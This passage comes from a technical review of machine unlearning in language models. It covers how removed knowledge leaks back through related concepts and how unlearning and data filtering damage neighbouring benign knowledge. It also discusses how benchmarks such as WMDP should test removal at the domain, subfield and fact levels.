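| Alias | Uses another name for the subject | 69.1% | 81.6% |
| General rule | Applies a rule to a particular case | 76.7% | 6.8% |
| Overlap | Combines several conditions | 74.7% | 87.9% |

Gradient ascent and RMU fail on nearly opposite kinds of questions. After gradient ascent, knowledge leaked most through elimination questions. RMU suppressed those fairly well but barely affected questions about general rules. A method called attention shifting even made the same model better at general-rule questions, with a score of −54.8%.

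Indirect questions don't always leak more. Across the 18 combinations of method and model, chain questions showed less forgetting than direct ones in 10 cases and more in the other 8. Chain questions may sometimes show more forgetting because damage to any step can produce a wrong answer. Many of the methods also did badly at removing direct answers, and in those cases a correct indirect answer needs no separate explanation. Qian and colleagues also tried several known ways of bringing the removed answers back without supplying new information. These often worked, usually better on multi-step questions than on direct ones.

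It is also unclear how much reasoning the models did. Karmim and colleagues found that models are often bad at combining two facts without writing out the steps. One of the benchmark's questions asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, and the removed fact is that he was a citizen of France. A model might remember that he was European. In that case it hasn't used the removed fact, but it still knows a broader one that gives part of the answer.

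### Changes at the root, the middle and the leaves

None of these tests compares levels. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, tried to do so in a paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They chose one fact from each of four subjects (biology, economics, history and physics) and had GPT-4o build a tree of questions around it. For the discovery of the DNA double helix, the levels look like this:

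- **Root:** what the double helix is
- **Intermediate:** how it changed molecular biology
- **Leaf:** how it influenced a particular field, such as genetics or medicine.

They then changed 13 models of 1 to 123 billion parameters at each level separately, using 1 to 10,000 training examples. Some changes used *knowledge editing*, which writes a new fact into the weights, and others used an unlearning method called ReLearn. Multiple-choice questions tested the changed fact directly, in reverse and through intermediate steps, and also tested unrelated knowledge.

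Editing tended to spread too far and alter related facts. Unlearning mostly failed to spread beyond its target. When the researchers sorted the failures they saw in open-ended answers, the most common kinds were:

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The old knowledge remains | 20% | 35% |
| Related knowledge changes too | 35% | 15% |
| The model contradicts itself | 30% | 12% |

(With the other three categories included, the editing column adds up to 130%, so some failures presumably count more than once.)

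Luo and colleagues also found that changes at the root reached a lower ceiling than changes at the leaves. They attribute this to the many connected facts that a change at the root has to stay consistent with. If this also applies to removal, a broad concept should be harder to remove than a detail.

The experiment supports both findings only weakly, because the training taught the models a replacement, such as 1955 instead of 1953 for the double helix, rather than removing anything. A model can learn to give the wrong year while the right one remains in its weights.

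The scores are also too low and too coarse to compare levels. Guessing gives 25%, and the graph comparing the three levels shows accuracies between about 20% and 23.5%, although the text describes leaf results as "near-perfect". Many unlearning scores didn't change. For example, Llama-3.3-70B scored 20.83% on biology at every level and with every amount of training. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/24, so each test probably had about 24 questions, and a single answer would move the result by about four percentage points.

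The levels are also labeled inconsistently, since the question about the year of the discovery is a leaf question in one diagram but a root question in the list of templates. All three levels concern the same fact, so they differ more in how general the questions sound than in how much knowledge they cover. According to the introduction, editing spreads too far at the higher levels, but according to the results, this happens at the lower ones. For four of the 13 models, the unlearning scores repeat the editing scores almost number for number, which looks like a copying mistake.

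The claim that unlearning stays too close to its target is still believable because UGBench also supports it. No similar evidence supports the lower ceiling at the root. An additional experiment in *KnowledgeSmith*, which unlearned five facts one after another, complicates the first claim. Accuracy on the first fact fell from 54.2% to 27.2%, so the later removals apparently spread to an earlier target.

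A change's failure to spread to related concepts isn't always a fault, because a developer who removes a concept wants the change to reach its children but not its siblings. A general measure of spreading counts spread to both.

### Parents and children

A hierarchy of medical records provides better evidence about levels. In *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI*, Wu, Patil and colleagues (2025) used a model that reads chest X-rays and text. They arranged anonymized records into eight invented hospitals with 64 patients and 512 imaging studies, each with a report in several sections. They fine-tuned the model until it had nearly memorized the records, then applied five unlearning methods at each level.

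In one experiment, they kept the sections to be forgotten the same and varied only how much of the hierarchy the unlearning request included. A request at the section level contained only the sections, while one at the hospital level also named the study, the patient and the hospital. They scored the model's written answers from 0 to 100, mostly by having GPT-4o grade their accuracy. The four existing methods gave these ranges:

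| Level of the request | Score on forgotten records | Score on retained records |
|---|---|---|
| Section | 48.9 to 52.3 | 54.2 to 56.5 |
| Hospital | 42.2 to 44.7 | 47.5 to 53.8 |

The wider request removed more and did more damage. We would expect this trade-off, but the study is unusual in being designed to measure it with everything else held constant. The design may not have fully succeeded, because the reported scores at the hospital level are identical to those from the main experiment, which was supposed to use a different selection of records.

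Another limitation is that the trade-off was observed in models that performed poorly. In the main experiment, a model retrained without the hospitals to be forgotten scored 19.1 on their records and 97.6 on the retained ones. The best unlearning method scored 38.6 and 53.2, so it left much of the targeted knowledge in place and lost almost half of what it was supposed to keep.

Wu and colleagues then tested leakage from the parents by adding the names of the hospital, patient and study to the prompt. When asked to reproduce the forgotten sections, models that had unlearned only sections or studies scored 36 to 47, compared with 33 to 41 for models that had unlearned whole patients or hospitals. Removing the parent gave some protection, perhaps because it also broke the link between the names and the records. But the section-level models had scored 52 to 56 on ordinary questions about forgotten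 sections, so it isn't clear that adding the names revealed more than those questions did.

This hierarchy organizes files more than concepts. A hospital's name doesn't help a model predict what is on an X-ray unless the model has memorized the connection. In a concept hierarchy, the parent carries information about its children, since anyone who knows what mammals are already knows a good deal about horses. Leakage from parents could therefore be worse for concepts than it was for records.

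Removing a broad concept from a model doesn't reliably remove the narrower concepts under it. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes removing the concept "dog" from two models that match images with captions. Afterward, one of them, CLIP, recognized 21.2% of the dogs in a general set of pictures, down from 66.4%. On a set of pet photographs labeled by breed, its accuracy on dogs fell from 73.2% to 31.5%. The other model's accuracy on the general category fell from 94.6% to zero, but it still identified the breed 10.8% of the time. These are single runs, so the exact numbers may not mean much.

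Yamashita and colleagues found that training a language model against a list of facts about a person left other facts about that person in place. A developer who tries to remove a domain can't assume that everything in it is gone, especially if the forget set consists mostly of general descriptions.

### Siblings that share features

Removed knowledge can leak back through sibling concepts because a model represents similar things in similar ways. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) studied this in text-to-image models. After some methods removed "horse", a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack still produced pictures of horses. Stronger methods prevented this but ruined pictures of donkeys.

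They argue that both problems have the same cause. Inside the model, the activations for horses overlap with those for donkeys and other similar animals. A method that leaves the shared region alone leaves a way to produce horses, and one that changes it damages donkeys. They call the overlapping share of the target's region $\kappa$, and prove under certain assumptions that the average disturbance to other concepts, $\gamma$, satisfies

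$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the model still produces the target, and $L$ measures how sensitive the model's images are to changes in the activations. For a given model, more overlap or more thorough removal increases the unavoidable damage.

None of the 13 methods tested both removed the target strongly and preserved its neighbors well. Averaged over five targets, the strongest method, STEREO, let indirect prompts recover the target only 3.5% of the time but scored 18.0 out of 100 for preserving neighbors. A gentler method, SEOT, scored 85.1 for preservation but allowed 24.5% recovery. STEREO's preservation score fell from about 32 for "castle", where the estimated overlap was 0.27, to about 2 for "dog", where it was 0.89. Even the score for "castle" is low, so overlap probably doesn't explain all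 the damage.

The general idea probably applies to text too, since language models also represent related facts in similar ways, as the sentences about Paris and Madrid showed. But the formula and the numbers don't carry over, because the researchers estimated the overlap and checked their assumptions in image generators.

Overlap also causes more trouble for some targets than for others. This suggests that a developer should look for a target that shares little with the knowledge around it, which could be at any level of the hierarchy. An isolated fact may be easier to separate than the subfield it belongs to, and biology as a whole may be easier to separate than a subfield that shares most of its concepts with ordinary biology.

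The jockey prompt in the image experiments works by association, since horses usually appear in pictures of racetracks. A language model can also infer a removed fact from facts that look nothing like it. The image experiments don't capture this difficulty, and even separating the target perfectly from its neighbors wouldn't prevent it.

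## Damage to benign neighboring knowledge

The overlap between related concepts also puts benign neighbors at risk, and the usual tests of general ability can easily miss the damage.

### What RMU's average score hid

When Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024, they could point to a loss of only one or two percentage points on MMLU. But MMLU covers 57 subjects, so even a disaster in one of them barely moves the average. The scores on the subjects closest to the two targets, hazardous biology and cybersecurity, look very different:

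| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |
| All subjects | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

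Random guessing would score 25%, so Zephyr-7B lost nearly all the virology knowledge that the test could detect. Its margin above guessing fell by half in computer security, but by only about a ninth in college biology.

Li and colleagues concluded that RMU removes too much, and they attributed this to the general Wikipedia text in the retain set. RMU was still far more precise than the older methods they tried. One of these, LLMU, lowered Zephyr-7B's score in college biology by about 14 points and its score on the hazardous questions by only four.

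They also ran RMU on three harmless targets, which they picked because these seemed fairly separate from the rest of MMLU:

| Removed | Accuracy on the target | Neighbor to keep | Accuracy on the neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% |
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% |

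The model lost about three quarters of its margin above guessing on jurisprudence and about a fifth on econometrics. It lost more than half on mathematics, but that margin was so small to begin with that the figure may not mean much. The method was the same and all three removal targets were whole academic subjects, so the damage depends on the neighboring subject as well as the level of the target. If jurisprudence counts as part of law, most of its loss was a success, so the developer has to decide whether it does before interpreting the score.

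### How damage fades with distance

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured the spread of damage more systematically. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They then used three unlearning methods to remove each set separately from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

The main measure was *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the passages targeted for removal, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same subject, and 2.4-fold on passages about the remaining subjects. On average, the order was the same for every method and both models. The other two methods changed perplexity far less on all the passages, including those they were supposed to remove.

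To compare damage with the amount of forgetting achieved, Su and colleagues used the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity on other text, after} / \text{before})}{\log(\text{perplexity on forgotten text, after} / \text{before})}$$

A value of 0 means that the removal did not harm the other text, and 1 means that it harmed that text as much as the target. The averages above give about 0.8 for text on the same subject and 0.5 for text on other subjects.

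On a multiple-choice test of the same models, the damage followed a similar order, but the gaps between categories were different. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 elsewhere, so knowledge of other subjects suffered almost as much as other knowledge of the same subject. This is close to a worst case, because the gradient ascent had no retain term, but it shows that targeting just 50 passages can cause widespread damage if the method is crude enough.

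Under identical settings, the damage also varied by a factor of about two between forget sets. Su and colleagues could predict much of this variation from measurements of the texts alone, using simple statistical models that explained 75% to 82% of the variation in $\rho$ for held-out subjects (again with gradient ascent on Llama). The similarity between the forget text and the other text was among the most useful predictors. A developer choosing between two targets could therefore roughly estimate the damage from each before removing either. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise found that the retained examples closest to the forget set inside the model deteriorate the most, and it proposes showing the model those examples more often during unlearning.

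### Knowledge holes

A fixed benchmark can only detect damage to the knowledge its questions cover. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, instead generated questions around each target. They define a *knowledge hole* as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer.

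They tested four methods. Three of them removed harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons from Mistral-7B: LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, which all train against the forget set while trying to preserve other answers. The fourth was RMU, applied to hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B. They produced two kinds of question:

- **Adjacent questions.** A language model took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions about them. If a forgotten passage contained the word "mix", a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking.
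- **Distant questions.** The researchers trained another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. It earned the highest reward for a valid question that produced gibberish, plus some reward for variety. The researchers kept only questions that had earned the highest reward.

Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the share of answers that got the lowest grade after unlearning. Before unlearning, that share was never above 1%.

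| Method | Adjacent questions | Distant questions | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | −2.3 points |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | −1.9 points |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | +0.1 points |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | −1.1 points |

The paper's headline figures, 75.2% and 98.7%, are the worst results in their columns and come from different methods. The search kept only questions that had already caused a failure, so the 98.7% mostly shows that the failures happen again when someone repeats the question. The share of ordinary questions on which RMU causes failures must be far lower, given the MMLU score.

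The adjacent questions are better evidence of what a user would notice, because the researchers didn't select them for producing failures. Even with the least damaging method, the model answered nearly a third of them extremely poorly, though its MMLU score didn't fall.

"Distant" is also a misleading name for the questions RMU failed. When Ko and colleagues sorted them by topic, they were still about subjects such as vaccines and viral genetics. Asked how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry, the model replied with nonsense. The other three methods failed on questions about cooking, folklore and entertainment. After NPOGD, for example, the model couldn't explain how to catch a butterfly. RMU's failures fit its MMLU scores, which fell sharply in subjects close to its target and little elsewhere.

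Much of the damage may come from insisting on complete removal. Ko and colleagues examined LLMU at several points during its training:

| Training step | Harmful answers remaining | Adjacent questions with the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 0.0% |
| 600 | 4% | 0.6% |
| 740 | 0% | 38.5% |

Removing the last 4% of harmful answers damaged benign knowledge far more than removing all the others. I wouldn't rely heavily on the exact numbers, because the damage varied a great deal between runs of a version of LLMU that updates all the weights. But a developer who demands a perfect score on the forget set may end up removing mostly benign knowledge.

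### Patching the holes

The obvious remedy is to add the failed questions to the material the model should keep. Ko and colleagues tried this in two ways, both with LLMU.

The first repair attempt was to train the unlearned model directly on the holes already found. One version restored the answers to all the adjacent questions but brought back 10% of the harmful answers, and a new search still found many holes. Another version left fewer holes but brought back 90% of the harmful answers.

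Then they put some of the holes into the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the original model. They did this three times, searching for new distant questions after each round:

| | Adjacent questions with the lowest grade | New distant questions with the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original unlearning | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Round 1 | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| Round 2 | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| Round 3 | 27.6% | 91.7% |

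The model never gave the harmful answers again, but adding some of the damaged benign questions to the retain set only partly restored its answers to them and damaged its answers to others. After the second round of additions, it did worse on adjacent questions than it had with no additions. A retain set seems to protect roughly what it contains, and nobody can list everything a model should keep.

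### Neighbors by wording and by context

Unlearning can damage knowledge that merely shares a word with the target, as well as knowledge of related subjects, which are the target's neighbors in the concept hierarchy. After removing the *Challenger* disaster from a model, Peleg and colleagues asked ten harmless questions that contained the word "Challenger". One method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the target. The model trained this way inserted "No" into six of the ten answers, and into two of ten when the word was written without its capital letter. A model trained with another method twice mentioned the disaster without being asked about it.

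*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports much milder damage from JensUn. It tested 400 questions on topics close to the forgotten ones, each in ten wordings, and found refusals or broken answers in 4.2% of cases. The rate ranged from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for questions near the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. However, these questions came from the retain set, so the model had trained on them, whereas the retain set in Peleg and colleagues' experiment never contained the word "Challenger". JensUn seems to do less damage to neighboring knowledge when the retain set covers it.

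Unlearning can damage even neighbors that share only the form of the forgotten text. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed unsafe answers from a model that reads images and text, then tested it on harmless tasks with a similar structure, such as writing step-by-step solutions. With RMU, the model lost more than 79% of its original quality on these tasks, although its scores on the standard tests fell only modestly. The paper's method, which keeps the most common patterns out of the forgetting step much as CIR does, preserved over 98% of the original quality. That result comes from a fixed set of tasks, so it doesn't rule out damage on others.

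Finally, a question can be entirely unrelated to the target and still fail because of what comes before it in the prompt. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked models which pigment makes plants green. After RMU, the model correctly answered chlorophyll. When the same question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity, the model produced gibberish. They found the same pattern on MMLU:

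| Method | MMLU alone | With target-related content inserted | After a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4% | 51.5% | 29.4% |
| RMU-LAT, a variant with adversarial training | 57.5% | 46.5% | 24.6% |
| RA² | 56.6% | 55.7% | 43.0% |

RMU scrambles activations on forget text, which seems to disrupt the rest of the prompt too. RA² instead moves these activations toward the nearest ones that occur on retain text, so that later layers can still process them. This roughly halved the loss after a WMDP question, but the remaining 13.6 points are still a lot. Some of that loss may come from the distraction of a longer prompt, which could also affect an ordinary model.

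Students who use a closed model can easily run into this kind of damage. A biology student's conversation will often mention viruses, and the model could then fail even simple questions.

### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Pretraining data filtering avoids this problem because it doesn't train the model to break down when the target appears in its input. But it still damages benign neighboring knowledge by discarding harmless text along with the target. The amount of harmless text it discards depends partly on the size of the pieces of text it removes.

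Rathi and Radford studied this with medicine as the target and biology as the neighbor to keep. They used medicine as a stand-in because models of the size they could afford have no truly dangerous abilities to remove. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and compared three filters with no filter at all:

- **Document filtering** drops every document that a classifier labels as medical.
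- **Token masking** leaves all the text in place, but the model gets no training on predicting the medical tokens.
- **Token removal** also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model can't read it either.

Their definition of medicine followed the topics of medical exams. It included virology, immunology and human physiology, but left out psychiatry, public health and childcare. This slightly odd boundary meant that they deliberately removed the virology that RMU had removed by accident.

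Medical text was spread throughout the data. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, while in 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those were not medical. A document filter therefore removes much harmless text and still leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps. If an article about greenhouse farming mentions food poisoning in one sentence, a token filter can remove the mention and keep the rest of the article.

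This helps explain why token filtering spared more biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

Rathi and Radford expressed the loss of medical knowledge as a slowdown in training. If $L$ is the filtered model's prediction loss on medical text, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs to reach } L}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering, compared with more than 7,000 with token removal.

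The 1.8-billion-parameter models were also tested on multiple-choice exams. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. On these exams, token filtering removed medical knowledge more thoroughly than document filtering did, but performance on the subjects to be kept was about the same with both methods.

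The slight loss in biology is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a whole domain. But these were small models, and even the unfiltered one wasn't strong in biology. A larger model with deeper knowledge of biology could lose more of it.

### What the filtered models did with health questions

The models still produced answers to questions about the removed subject. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the answer from one model with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat. Another answer recommended keeping the lungs out of the sun. On common health questions, token filtering made answers at least ten times less correct, while document filtering did less damage. Confident nonsense is arguably worse for an ordinary user than a refusal, so a developer who removes a domain also has to train the model to refuse questions about it.

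Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, which was easier after token removal than after document filtering. The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The document-filtered model refused other requests almost as often as health questions. A test of knowledge alone would not detect this damage.

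Most of the gain in durability over RMU also came from filtering tokens. At the largest model size, relearning medicine took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after token masking, and 13 times as many after token removal.

Token filtering makes it harder for a model to distinguish topics within the removed domain. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on models' activations to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The classifiers worked much less well on token-filtered models than on unfiltered or document-filtered ones. They could still separate medical text from other text, so a developer could train a token-filtered model to refuse everything medical. Training it to discuss migraines but not infections would be harder, because the model barely distinguishes the two. Rathi and Radford ran this test only on their smallest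 models, with 61 million parameters, so the problem may be less severe in larger models.

### Breadth and precision as separate choices

A finer filter preserved more biology knowledge without narrowing the target, so developers can choose how broad a target to remove separately from how precisely to remove it. They can pick a broad target for its safety margin and then use a finer filter to reduce the damage to benign knowledge.

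Some of the damage attributed to wide removal may come from filtering whole documents instead of tokens. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter badly damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science, but it dropped whole articles on those subjects to remove the biology in them. A token filter might have removed much of the same biology and left the rest. It might also have kept the harmless parts of the many off-target documents that O'Brien and colleagues discarded whole.

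RMU targeted a narrow, hazardous subfield but also removed knowledge of introductory virology. Choosing a narrow target does little to help students if the method also removes knowledge outside it.

However, finer filtering probably helps most when individual words reveal the subject, as "catheter" signals medicine in almost any sentence. Hazardous virology text uses mostly the same words as harmless virology text, and the danger may lie in how a passage combines them. Rathi and Radford themselves say that filtering with classifiers is hard to get right for dual-use information. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris use pairs of harmful and benign examples to try to mark this kind of boundary, but for unlearning in models that are already trained, and for less dangerous subjects.

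Experts wouldn't have to mark every hazardous word to train a token classifier. Rathi and Radford trained classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. But the classifiers have to be accurate, because even a small increase in the error rate made filtering noticeably less effective. Filtering more aggressively to make up for a poor classifier lowered performance in all areas.

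A classifier also identifies tokens about a subject, which aren't necessarily the tokens that teach a model the subject. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates how much each training token contributes to a given ability. In a test with one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, removing tokens based on these estimates raised the loss on hazardous-biology questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for tokens chosen at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, and a comparison with a good classifier would be more useful, with both methods doing equal damage to benign biology knowledge. If such estimates prove more precise, they would help most at the level of the hazardous subfield, where the wording gives a classifier little information.

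## How to test removal at each level

A test of removal needs questions about both what should be gone and what should remain, because forgetting scores alone can favor the worse method. In Wu and colleagues' medical-records experiment, a version of their method that ignored sibling records got better forgetting scores, but its scores on the records to be kept fell even further.

The questions about what should remain are most useful when they come from close to the target, and what counts as close depends on the level:

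| Level | What should be gone | What should remain | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain, such as medicine | Knowledge of every subfield | The nearest kept domain, such as biology, and general knowledge | Rathi and Radford; Glarou and Jaggi |
| Subfield, such as hazardous biology | Answers to hazardous questions | Answers to benign questions under the same parent | WMDP with parts of MMLU, as in O'Brien and colleagues; Kale and Harris, for less dangerous subjects |
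| Fact, such as who Ron's sister is | The fact in any wording or direction, and the chains of facts that imply it | Other facts about the same people or event | Peleg and colleagues; UGBench; Wang and colleagues |

### Domains

Rathi and Radford measured prediction loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers from other fields. They had a language model remove misplaced documents from each collection, since a biology collection full of medical papers would make the filter look more damaging than it is.

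Loss is useful for testing small models, because even their smaller unfiltered models scored too low on multiple-choice exams to show whether filtering had any effect. But loss favors a filter that works by not training the model to predict medical words, so they also tested their largest models on exams and ordinary health questions.

A high average loss could also come from a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and found that the loss had risen broadly across the words in biology articles.

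Test documents should be selected independently of the filter used on the training data. Glarou and Jaggi used one classifier both to remove medical documents and to label some of their test documents, so any kind of medical text it failed to detect would stay in the training data and also go unlabeled in the test. They added medical papers and question sets from other sources to reduce this problem. However, they averaged the results of four question sets, which could hide that the model still does well in one branch of medicine.

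Their results also show why the nearest kept domain needs its own score. At the largest model size, RMU and DETER both raised the loss on general questions by 0.16, but RMU raised the loss on biology questions by 1.13 and DETER by 0.59.

### Subfields

Tests at this level should pair the hazardous questions with benign ones from the same parent concept. Kale and Harris criticize WMDP because researchers usually pair it with general tests such as MMLU, which aren't matched to the hazardous questions.

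O'Brien and colleagues partly fixed this by splitting MMLU into one part with high-school and college biology and another with the 53 subjects that have little to do with biology. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. That is reasonable, but the split would have missed RMU's worst damage, which was in introductory virology. I would report virology separately and let readers decide whether a loss there counts as success or damage.

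The hazardous questions also need to match the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) searched the official forget set for words of at least seven characters from each correct WMDP answer. At least one word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many matches were coincidental. This check is crude, since many technical terms are shorter. But if the mismatch is real, a method that removes exactly what is in the forget set will score worse on WMDP than a method whose effects extend beyond it.

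### Facts

A test for facts should include paraphrases, reversed questions and questions that require inference, because each can recover facts that direct questions miss.

Wang and colleagues designed a test of inference for DUMIC. They extracted relationships from the Harry Potter books and merged different names for the same character, such as Lily Evans and Lily Potter. They asked each model about the relationships, offering four answers and an "Unknown" option. They counted a fact as known only if the model chose the right answer with enough confidence.

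Next they looked for chains of known facts that imply the target. A chain is only as strong as its weakest fact, so if $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$ after unlearning, the confidence of a chain $P$ is

$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} u(t)$$

If a model assigns 90% confidence to Arthur Weasley being Ron's father and 60% to his being Ginny's, the chain linking Ron to Ginny scores 60%, the lower of the two. Unlearning succeeds only if the target fact and every chain leading to it score no higher than a chosen threshold. Each model gets its own questions because models store different facts, but using different questions makes their scores harder to compare.

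Relearning tests should use questions about facts left out of the retraining, as Deeb and Roger's did. Sondej and colleagues retrained their models on paraphrases of half the WMDP questions they used and tested them on the other half, 95 questions in biology and 149 in cybersecurity. They measured damage on other text from the same field.

Many tests avoid real facts by first teaching a model invented ones. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that training models on the material for two popular benchmarks made them much worse at following instructions, before any unlearning began. Comparing such a model only before and after unlearning is weak evidence of how the method would affect a model without this damage.

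### Guessing the answers to WMDP

Even a well-chosen set of questions can overstate a model's knowledge if the model can guess the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. A model could therefore lose all its knowledge of the subject and still score far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

Three larger models scored 55%, 51% and 50% when given the answer choices without the questions. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly. If their successes had been unrelated, we would expect only about 180 such questions, so the models were probably using many of the same clues.

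O'Brien and colleagues made two repaired sets. The first drops those 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The second doesn't show the model the choices. It scores each answer separately by the probability the model assigns to it, corrected for length, and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. For this second set, they excluded 197 questions that only make sense with all the choices visible, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076.

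| | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 | The 1,076 without visible choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 53% | 73% | 43% | 36% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 49% | 35% | 24% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 57% | 34% | 27% |

The test format greatly affects the conclusion. The model with the strong filter kept more than half of the unfiltered model's margin above 25% on the full set, but none of it when the answer choices were not shown.

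Neither repair is perfect. The first removed only the questions that all three models answered correctly from the choices alone. The published scores imply that the models would still get about 34%, 29% and 27% of the remaining 868 questions right that way. The filtered models scored 34% and 35% when they also saw the questions, so those scores may reflect very little knowledge, although smaller models are probably worse at guessing.

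The 405 dropped questions still had some use, since the strong filter lowered accuracy on them by 24 percentage points, the largest drop in the table. Some of them may be answerable without the question because only one choice is a true statement. For example, if one choice is "whales are mammals" and the others call them fish, you can pick the right one without seeing the question, but only if you know something about whales.

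Hiding the choices makes the test less sensitive. Gemma-3 4B, another open model, beat the unfiltered model by nine percentage points on the 868 questions, but both scored 36% when the choices were hidden. A model that scores near 25% in this format could therefore still have some knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether filtering had merely left the model unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two percentage points, so the gap of roughly ten points between them remained.

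On multiple-choice tests, guessing can be mistaken for relearning. Sondej and Yang examined 28 WMDP cybersecurity questions after retraining an unlearned model. The correct answer was the longest choice in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, but in only one of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but retraining may have partly restored a tendency to pick long, detailed answers. Open-ended questions would avoid this problem, but according to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, researchers have mostly used multiple choice to test whether capabilities were removed.

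### A model that never learned the target

The best comparison for an unlearned model is a *reference model*, trained in the same way but without the target. Its score is a more realistic goal than zero or the score expected from guessing.

In a Harry Potter test by Xu and colleagues, a model retrained without the forget set still scored 28.9 on questions about the books, presumably because it had learned about them from other text. Gradient ascent on the books lowered this score to zero, so the resulting model would look better than the retrained reference model if only forgetting were measured. But gradient ascent also lowered the score on knowledge to be kept to zero, whereas the retrained model scored 74.5.

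A reference model is easy to get when researchers add the target knowledge themselves. They can fine-tune a second copy of the model without that knowledge, as Kale and Harris did with their benign examples. Researchers who train small models from scratch can also train a reference model on filtered data.

Pretraining filtered models gets expensive quickly as model size increases. O'Brien and colleagues needed about five days on 128 GPUs for each 6.9-billion-parameter model, and their computing contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. They released both the filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one. The comparison isn't exact, because the filters also removed harmless biology and probably missed some of the dangerous material.

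For most other models, outsiders don't have the training data and couldn't afford to retrain anyway. Xu and colleagues write that safety-critical subjects may need stronger references, such as retrained models or better substitutes for them.

### Stating the relearning budget

A reference model is just as important for relearning. Glarou and Jaggi report

$$\text{relative cost} = \frac{\text{tokens the tested model needs to recover}}{\text{tokens the filtered model needs to recover}}$$

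where recovery means matching the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. If a model needs far fewer tokens than one that never saw the target text, it probably still had much of the knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the ratio for RMU was only 0.15 compared with the weak filter. A ratio near 1 is what we'd expect if the knowledge is gone. A ratio well above 1, like DETER's, shows that the method makes the model harder to train on the subject, which isn't the same as knowing less.

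Testers also have to state the training budget. O'Brien and colleagues compiled the longest relearning runs in earlier work on dual-use biology, which ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, with 1 to 128 examples per step. A short run can show that a method fails, but a claim that a method resists relearning needs a long run with well-chosen training settings, since a model can seem durable just because the tester trained it badly. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, looked for the settings that restored each model fastest.

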